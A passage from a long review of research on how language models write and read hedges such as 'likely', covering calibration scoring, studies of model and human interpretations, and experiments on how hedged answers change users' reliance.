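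The panels were also small, and the attention check could have affected the result. Terranova and colleagues excluded readers who gave a high-certainty expression a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty one a maximum above 60%. The check removes careless readers, but it can also remove careful ones who find the expression weaker or stronger than the certainty level GPT-5 mini used it for. Three of the ten Hindi readers failed the check.

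The researchers estimated how readers would interpret unrated hedges by combining the distributions of the most similar rated expressions. These estimates missed readers' average by 7.5 points, compared with 15 for a trained classifier and 18 for a fine-tuned language model. Training worked better for Tao and colleagues, probably because their classifier had thousands of rated sentences to learn from.

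The researchers then used the lookup to score the hedges of their 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the hedges were worse calibrated than token probabilities (logits) and repeated sampling, but better than stated percentages. The models tended to give round percentages such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Some of their confidences, both in percentages and in words, were below 25%, which makes little sense for the best of four options.

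Training models to follow instructions made token probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. Larger models were better calibrated by every method.

Models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate in English, which explained part of the gap, but language still predicted calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For hedges, some of the remaining gap could come from errors in the meanings assigned to the phrases, since a panel of seven or eight readers may misjudge what a typical speaker would understand.

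In the test without answer options, hedges had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities, but neither helped much in deciding which answers to trust, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55. Only about a quarter of the answers were correct, and the researchers ran this test on only five models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

### A score based on readers

A score can avoid most of these difficulties by starting from the numbers that people would act on. Let R be one reader's number for a hedge, m the average over readers, and p the true chance that the answer is correct. As for any probability word, the average excess Brier cost is the squared error of the mean reading plus the variance of the readings. Squaring R − p shows why:

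(R − p)² = (R − m)² + 2(R − m)(m − p) + (m − p)²

Averaged over readers, the first term is the variance, and the middle term disappears because R − m is zero on average.

In the earlier example, a model writes "probably" for answers that are right 90% of the time, and readers take the word to mean 70%. If 70% is only their average, and their readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the cost is

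(0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.15² = 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625

A converter that uses only the average would report 0.04 and miss more than a third of the cost.

The variance in readers' interpretations can also change which word is best. For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, the averages for "highly likely" and "almost certain" in Kucharski's data, 85.3% and 94.0%, are about equally close. But readers agree much more about "almost certain", so its penalty is 0.005, versus 0.014 for "highly likely". Part of this difference may come from participants who misread "highly likely" as "highly unlikely". The Brier score also penalizes overstatement and understatement equally, while a doctor might prefer to err on the side of caution.

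To score a whole set of answers, group them by hedge. If a hedge appears on a share f of the answers, and a share a of those answers is correct, the average Brier score of the readers is

Σ f · [a(1 − a) + (m − a)² + variance]

summed over the hedges. The first term rewards a model for using different words for stronger and weaker answers. Take a model with 50 answers that each have a 90% chance of being correct and 50 that each have a 60% chance. Calling all of them "likely" gives readers an average score of 0.199, using the quiz figures. Calling the stronger half "almost certain" reduces it to 0.181. A model that put "fifty-fifty" on everything would score about 0.25, so the trick that works for cMFG fails here.

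Wang and colleagues already compute something close to this when they calculate Brier scores by drawing random values from each phrase's distribution. The average score over many draws matches the formula's result if the distribution comes from readers' numbers. If GPT-4o generated the distribution, the score reflects how GPT-4o interprets the phrases. The formula also assumes that readers have no information besides the hedge. If they know something about the subject, or if the event is rare or frightening, researchers have to collect readers' interpretations in that context.

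Averaging (R − p)² over a small panel of readers gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the total penalty. Separating the part due to the average reading from the part due to disagreement is harder. With ten readers and a standard deviation of 15 points, on average, chance adds 0.15²/10, or about 0.002, to the estimate of (m − p)² and lowers the observed variance by the same amount. This bias hardly matters when (m − p)² is 0.04, but it would matter when comparing two hedges whose average readings are both within five points of the truth.

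## How language models use and read uncertainty words

Scoring a language model by the probabilities readers assign to its uncertainty words tests how well it writes those words. Models also have to read them, for example when they summarize a medical report or rate another model's hedges, and a model can be good at writing them but bad at reading them, or the reverse. It might correctly say that most people take "likely" to mean about 75%, yet be right only half the time when it uses "likely" in its own answers. The 75% reflects what the model has learned about English, while the 50% reflects how well its words match its own accuracy.

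### Reading somebody else's "likely"

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" to 94 people and ten language models, and asked how probable the statement was from Maria's point of view. Readers couldn't check the statements, so they had little except the phrase to guide them. Answers were given to the nearest 5%, and each answer's score was the percentage of people who had given the same answer for that phrase. Someone who always gave the most common answer would have averaged 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, GPT-4 scored 24.4 and the weakest model, Gemma 2B, scored 8.1. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than individual people.

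The measure rewards typical answers, so this result doesn't mean that the models understood the phrases better than people did. A person who always uses "likely" for 85% is using the word unusually but not incorrectly. The models' answers also varied much less than people's, so a model could estimate the average reading of a hedge well and still underestimate how much readers disagree. That disagreement is part of the readers' Brier penalty.

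Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. Of the 17 phrases they tested, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points from people's for "likely" and 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

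Both results can be right, because the tests differed. Tang and colleagues tested whether 15 answers from each model had the same distribution as the answers of 123 people in the University of Illinois survey. One person who answered 15 times might well fail that test too. Belem and colleagues only required a model to be closer to the crowd than a typical person was. GPT-4's mean readings were about five points from the crowd's, compared with nine for individual people.

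For some phrases, the language of the prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, the median estimate for "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. The translation may explain a change that large. The IPCC's Chinese edition, for example, translated "unlikely" as "impossible".

The models in both studies are now several generations old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability words without context. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and assigned almost the same probabilities to "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They assigned somewhat higher probabilities to the other words than people did in the 20 studies that Mosteller and Youtz combined in 1990. The largest difference was for "possible", which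 averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

Some of the difference may come from the choice of benchmark. The table shows the sum of the average readings for each pair of opposites, which would be 100% if the two readings were equally far above and below 50%.

| Pair | 19 models | Mosteller and Youtz | Kucharski's quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" and "unlikely" | 96% | 85% | 92% |
| "Probable" and "improbable" | 91% | 84% | 85% |
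| "Very likely" and "very unlikely" ("highly" in the quiz) | 96% | 93% | 95% |

The models' total for "likely" and "unlikely" is 11 points above the 1990 figure but only four points above Kucharski's. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals still differ by about six points. People's average for "possible" also depends on the source. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists it as 46% in its table of human readings, which is much closer to the models' figure.

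The abstract of *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes an upward bias for negative words in particular. In the direct test, however, the models' numbers exceeded human values by only about two points more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". That difference was borderline statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their numbers.

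### When a model's beliefs affect its reading

Belem and colleagues also used 60 general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. If Maria believes it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, a model should infer the same probability as if she believed it "likely" that Quito is, because the question is about Maria's confidence. Yet the six models that had matched people best gave probabilities that averaged seven points lower for false statements than for true ones, while people showed a much smaller difference. For "possible", the models' difference was almost 50 points.

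As with base rates, the readings can be described as a weighted average of the word's own meaning and the reader's belief. If a model is certain whether each statement is true, its belief is either 100% or 0%, so the gap between its readings for statements it believes true and those it believes false shows how much weight that belief gets. A gap of seven points means the belief gets 7% of the weight, and a gap of 50 points means it gets as much weight as the speaker's word.

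Using background knowledge often makes sense when deciding whether something is true, but not when reporting what somebody else thinks. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each of which said that scientists considered a claim "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The weaker vaccine headline misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were, though many people would prefer it because the claim is false.

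A model that judges another model's hedges could make the same mistake and assign more confidence to claims it would itself rate as true. The gap also appeared with 400 further science statements, ranging from 6 to 17 points in nine of the ten models. It is less clear whether current models still do this, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* used single words without attaching them to claims.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

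A writer also has to choose words for a probability. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to choose a phrase, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next one would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than random guessing but was far from consistent, and it often kept the same phrase when the probability changed.

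Newer models are better at choosing likelihood words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose stronger likelihood words as the peak of a distribution moved up the scale, and always used the same word for the same peak, although the prompt never stated where the peak was. Models had more trouble with words for certainty. None used the whole list, and all mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however wide or narrow the distribution was.

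*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested how consistently models convert numbers to words and back. A model received a random number from 0 to 100, chose a phrase for it, and then, in a separate query, gave a number for that phrase. If it turned 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the error was seven points. Some error is unavoidable because there are far fewer phrases than numbers. The frontier models were consistent in both directions, while a few of the 19 models did no better than chance.

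### How often a model is right when it says "likely"

A language model that has learned uncertainty words may still use them inaccurately. To find out how often a model is right when it uses "likely", researchers have to collect answers that contain the word and count the correct ones. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* uses a similar method called VOCAL, which fits a number to each phrase based on a model's right and wrong answers. For GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions, "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.355, compared with 0.853 in a table of 115 phrases based on human studies. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's expressions of uncertainty are not aligned with people's.

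VOCAL gives each phrase i a value cᵢ between 0 and 1. The confidence c of an answer is the average value of its phrases, and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The method looks for the values that minimize

average of [−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)] + γ · Σ Wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

The first part penalizes high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. The second part pulls similar phrases together, so that information about common phrases can be used for rare ones. Wᵢⱼ measures how much the text of two phrases overlaps, and γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the pull. Text overlap is a poor guide to meaning, since "likely" and "unlikely" share most of their letters.

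Suppose a phrase appears alone in n answers, of which k are correct. Without the second part, the total penalty for those answers is

−k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c)

and it is smallest when c = k/n. The fitted value is therefore an estimate of how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. It doesn't show what the model "means" by it. GPT-4o could read "very likely" as 90% and still have a fitted value of 0.355, if it often attached the phrase to wrong answers.

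A phrase's value is the model's accuracy when it uses that phrase, so the value also depends on the questions. If a model that says "very likely" is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, the phrase has no single value for that model. For GPT-3.5, the value of "not completely confident" was 0.760 on the science questions and 0.003 on medical exam questions.

Difficulty can't explain all of the variation, because on the same medical questions "likely" had a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. Rare phrases are a more plausible cause. VOCAL learned from 300 questions per dataset, and the answers contained dozens of phrases. If a phrase appears in ten answers and its true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 14 points. If it appears only once, its observed accuracy has to be 0% or 100%. Some of the phrases may also not be hedges. Medical exams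 ask for the "most likely" cause, and an answer may repeat those words only because they were in the question.

The figures for GPT-4o may not be accuracies. All 23 values in its table are multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31), and all 18 values in GPT-3.5's table for the same dataset are multiples of 1/25. Accuracies based on different numbers of answers would not follow this pattern. It would make sense if the researchers had rounded a narrow range of scores and then rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They describe such rescaling for a calibration test, but not for these tables. If they also rescaled these tables, the value of 0.000 for "likely" means only that no phrase scored lower, and 0.355 is not a probability. Seven other phrases also have a value of 0.355, including "because" and "can".

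VOCAL is more convincing as a way to rank answers, which depends only on the order of the values. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 when scored with the human table, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted table. People's readings of its hedges can therefore be a bad guide to when GPT-4o is right.

### The same hedge on different questions

Other researchers have directly tested whether a model's hedges mean the same thing across tasks. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers with each hedge were correct and found that this rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* instead measured the model's internal confidence, based on agreement across repeated answers. This test is easier to pass,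 because a model could use "perhaps" when it is 90% confident as long as it did so on every task.

The study prompted 13 models to hedge when unsure and tested them on 11 datasets. The researchers calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedge on others. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was easy to predict because it was nearly the same behind every hedge. This also means that its choice of hedge was uninformative.

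Most models seemed to keep their hedges in roughly the same order across datasets when the ranking included "no hedge". Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models could distinguish answers that needed a hedge from answers that didn't, but they did not choose consistently between hedges.

People have a similar problem. Weather forecasters gave "chance" one meaning for rain and others in medicine. Models can also change their hedges when the questions stay the same. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral conversation, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. In the role of a citizen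 addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. How well the words matched the correctness of the answers also varied drastically between roles.

### Why models rarely hedge unprompted

Yona and colleagues' models did not hedge at all without special instructions. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a similar result in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), for which they gave nine models multiple-choice exam questions in 2023. Only 5% of answers to the plain prompt contained any expression of certainty or doubt. The share rose to 65% when the prompt included a request for one.

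The added instructions did not make the models cautious, though. Across all the prompts that included them, 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with strengtheners were right more often than answers with hedges (53% against 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

Ulmer and colleagues measure this kind of information with Yule's Y, which is 1 if strengtheners appear only with correct answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and 0 if there is no relationship. It can be calculated from the odds ratio R:

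R = (0.53 / 0.47) / (0.32 / 0.68) ≈ 2.4

Y = (√R − 1) / (√R + 1) ≈ 0.2

So the models in Zhou and colleagues' study were much closer to having no relationship than to a perfect one.

In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, according to Ulmer and colleagues.

The text that models learn from may partly explain how they express certainty. Ulmer and colleagues found more strengtheners than hedges in three of four datasets of example conversations for training chatbots. Phrases that were frequent in a range of public texts also tended to be frequent in models' answers. The correlation was moderate, and the researchers could not check whether the models had trained on those texts.

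The evidence is stronger for a second cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that models used more hedges than strengtheners before this training and more strengtheners than hedges after it. They also used a public reward model to score responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, responses that began with a strengthener 0.82, and those that began with a hedge −1.86.

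The preference data showed the same pattern, but weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so people may have rejected some of these answers for their content rather than their hedges. The reward-model test is better evidence because it changed the wording of the answer but kept the subject the same. However, it covered only one public reward model, and companies' own reward models may behave differently.

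People did not favour expressions of certainty either. Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in the answers they rejected, and plain statements did best. This fits how most models write by default, which is to state things plainly.

### Hedges, refusals and scores inside one model

A model can express uncertainty by hedging, saying "I don't know" or giving a low confidence score. If all three depended on the same internal mechanism, improving one might improve the others. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for a shared mechanism in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used 450 short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes. In 150 of them, the clues ruled out every box but one, so the model should have written that the object "is" there. In the other 300, the clues left more than one possible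 box, so "might be" was correct.

The researchers then searched the model's activations for *features*, recurring patterns that a separate tool can isolate. They selected 20 that were more active in the uncertain stories and that made the model more likely to use words such as "might". Finally, they tripled the strength of these features in stories where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of answer | Wrongly certain in uncertain stories | Errors corrected by boosting |
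|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "might be" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Hedges and refusals therefore share part of their mechanism. Switching off the 20 features reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero, while switching off the matching features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model answers confidently by default, unless a small group of features is strong enough to override this.

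The result for scores is harder to interpret. The model already gave "5" a probability of 0.95 in its mistaken answers, so the boost may have been too small to change them. The prompt was also ambiguous, because it asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that correctly concluded that the object "might" be in the box could reasonably be certain of that conclusion.

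The stories also test only one kind of uncertainty. The prompt contains all the relevant facts, and the model has to detect that they don't settle the question. To avoid inventing a date of birth, by contrast, a model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge. It is still unknown whether the same 20 features respond to such gaps, or whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, work in the same way.

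*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) also found that words and numbers had different effects. The researchers inserted expressions of confidence into factual statements and measured how much probability small and medium-sized open models gave to each possible answer. Adding "possibly" reduced the models' overconfidence more reliably than adding "I'm 0% confident that". In two models, "certainly" reduced it as well. People can also take "certain" as a sign of doubt, but the experiment doesn't show that the models did so for the same reason.

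### What models' hedging lacks

Most research on how models express confidence is about numbers. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published since 2022 and found that 61% of methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. They argue that models should imitate human communication by using similar words for similar levels of confidence in every conversation, adapting to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explaining why they are unsure. An explanation such as "I'm not sure, because the two sources give different dates" helps the user know what to check. Models also need to do this in languages other than English, for which there is very little data on how readers interpret hedges.

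Imitating how people hedge has a drawback, because people also hedge to be polite, especially to those with more power. The models that hedged more for a monarch were arguably copying this habit. Zhou and colleagues suggest designing models' expressions of uncertainty to make users think and reduce their reliance on the models, even if people would not naturally speak that way.

Consistency and personalization can also conflict. If a model describes the same 70% chance as "likely" to one user and "probable" to another, users can't learn from each other what its words mean. A model could avoid much of this problem by keeping a single scale of confidence and converting it into each user's vocabulary at the end, as Karelitz and Budescu did for human forecasters. But conversion can only preserve distinctions the model already makes, and so far most models barely distinguish one hedge from another.

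## How hedged answers change users' trust and reliance

A person can understand "I'm not sure" and still act on the answer that follows, so researchers also measure *reliance*, meaning whether people accept a model's answer or use it as their own. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. A hedge that makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a drop in acceptance doesn't show that the hedge helped.

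### What users infer from ordinary answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well models' internal confidence and users' estimates separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then had 122 people read 40 questions each, with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC for the models' confidence and for the participants' estimates.

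| Model | Internal confidence | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers to trust, although the models had fairly good information about this. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better than others.

Users' estimates also had a much higher ECE than the models' internal confidence. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. To cover the whole range of confidence, the researchers included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right, so someone who expected a model's normal accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice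 of questions doesn't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer answers seem more reliable

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer) with three lengths. Explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. The researchers varied the style without regard to the model's real confidence.

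Stronger wording and longer explanations both raised users' estimates. Users trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the extra text did not help them identify the right answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

People who can explain something in detail often know the subject. A language model can explain a wrong answer at the same length as a right one, so detail is a much less useful sign of knowledge. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People over-relied less when there were source citations or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance on an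 AI's predictions, but much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and people's decisions were no more accurate overall. A hedge and a long explanation in the same answer may therefore partly offset each other's effect on reliance.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used the data from their second experiment to simulate a model whose wording depends on its internal confidence. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the responses that said "not sure" below the lower one, "somewhat sure" between the two, or "sure" above the higher one. In this subset, users' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones for all three models, but they were still generally less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence.

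Participants in the experiment saw hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence. People who always saw informative hedges might learn to give them more weight.

On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of these answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who learns that answer C is doubtful still has to know whether to choose A, B or D, though outside the experiment they could look it up.

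### Hedges that prompt people to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but …") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but …"). These hedges resemble the "I am" and "It is" wordings that psychologists have compared.

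| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it, were less willing to use it and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. All four differences were statistically significant, but impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of these measures. People without the AI gave the most correct answers, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

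The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other only in people's willingness to use the system. Agreement with the answer a hedge was attached to fell more in the impersonal group, from 85% to 71%, than in the first-person group, where the drop from 80% to 73% was not significant.

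First-person hedges may have made people more careful with the system as a whole. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the impersonal group. The group that never saw a hedge also answered correctly 33% of the time when the AI was wrong.

Randomly placed hedges improved accuracy, which is surprising because people who simply agreed less often would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The hedges probably prompted people to check the answers, which can separate right from wrong even when the hedges are random. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not.

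### When a hedge does more good than harm

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues shows how often people answered correctly with and without a hedge.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge therefore cost 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let a be the share of its answers that are right, h_R the share of right answers that it hedges and h_W the share of wrong answers that it hedges. If L is the loss from hedging a right answer and G the gain from hedging a wrong one, the change in users' accuracy is

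(1 − a) · h_W · G − a · h_R · L

If hedges are placed at random, h_R and h_W are equal, and the result is positive only if a is below G / (G + L), which is 74% for first-person hedges and 57% for impersonal ones. Random hedges helped in this experiment because the AI was right only half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the same hedges would have made users less accurate.

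Hedges can still help with a more accurate system if it hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. At 90% accuracy, the required ratio is

h_W / h_R > a · L / ((1 − a) · G) = (0.9 × 3.0) / (0.1 × 8.4) ≈ 3.2

So the system would have to hedge wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. These thresholds are rough because they come from four right and four wrong answers, and they are based on weighting every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong drug dose is much worse than spending a few minutes checking a right one, hedging could be worthwhile even at a lower ratio.

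### Hedges on the wrong answers only

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared accurately targeted hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In recorded puzzle games, a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each of the model's moves or intervene, for example by undoing the move or asking for an explanation. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

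| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description gave them something to compare with their instructions, which helped them reject wrong moves without making the model sound less confident. When wrong moves were also hedged, people judged moves about as well as those who could see the board. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and a real system would not have those answers.

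For the more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model how probable each piece was and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. The hedge was nearly useless as a warning, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People accepted only 49% of the hedged moves that were right, while another group accepted 87% of the same moves with the description alone. They also accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves than the other group did (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took a missing hedge to mean that the model was sure.

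The overall differences from the description alone were not statistically significant, so the study shows more clearly that these hedges failed to help than that they did harm. The test was also hard, because the model's uncertainty on these moves had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. On a wider set of moves, the AUROC for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. If each model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge on 57–68% of wrong moves and 41–48% of right ones, or about 1.4 times as often on wrong moves. By the calculation from the medical questions, that would be enough for a system with accuracy up to about 80%, but not for one with 90% accuracy.

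### Words, percentages and sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of words and numbers. Each of 5,151 US adults read one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing added.

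Indicators of low confidence reduced the answers' perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the researchers did not detect a difference in this effect between words and percentages. The drop was small, given that 30% confidence should mean the answer is probably wrong. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it used words rather than percentages. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

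People may have reacted weakly to the percentages because they did not know what the numbers measured. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, a belief that gives users less reason to check it themselves.

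This experiment can't show whether words or numbers lead to better decisions, because participants rated a single answer and did not have to act on it. It also did not test a format that combined words and numbers, which worked well in the studies of intelligence and climate reports.

More detailed numbers can also have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which was right half the time. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others for each reasoning step or each word. Scores for individual words made people agree with the model more, and scores for reasoning steps made them check outside sources less. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. People who saw a diagram of scored reasoning steps may have thought that somebody had already checked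 the answer, whereas the hedges in Kim and colleagues' study led some people to search for themselves.

### Reliance in different languages

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance by showing people only the start of an AI's answer. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. Reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". Chance could explain part of the gap between those two, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

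In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the task with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the start of an AI's answer, and the person chose whether to use that answer or look it up later. The researchers separately prompted models to express confidence on translated exam questions and counted how often strongly worded answers, such as "It is definitely B", were wrong.

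| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row shows the estimated share of strongly worded answers that would be wrong and that the user would rely on. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the estimates run from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. Nobody observed people relying on these wrong answers. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. If they notice some of the errors, the estimates are too high.

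It also leaves out how often models use strong wording. Among GPT-4o's answers that expressed confidence, 53% were strongly worded in German and 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were weakly worded, so at most 41% were strongly worded. Multiplying by these shares gives about 5.1% of answers that expressed confidence in German, 3.1% in English and at most 4.8% in Japanese. Japanese is no longer the worst by this measure. However, the calculation ignores wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge.

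Bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Several of GPT-4o's most common hedges in Japanese ended in a phrase that means "I think". According to linguistic studies cited by Rathi and colleagues, Japanese speakers use such phrases by default, so they are weaker evidence of doubt. A model that translates its English hedges literally could therefore sound less doubtful in Japanese than in English.

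### The costs of hedging often

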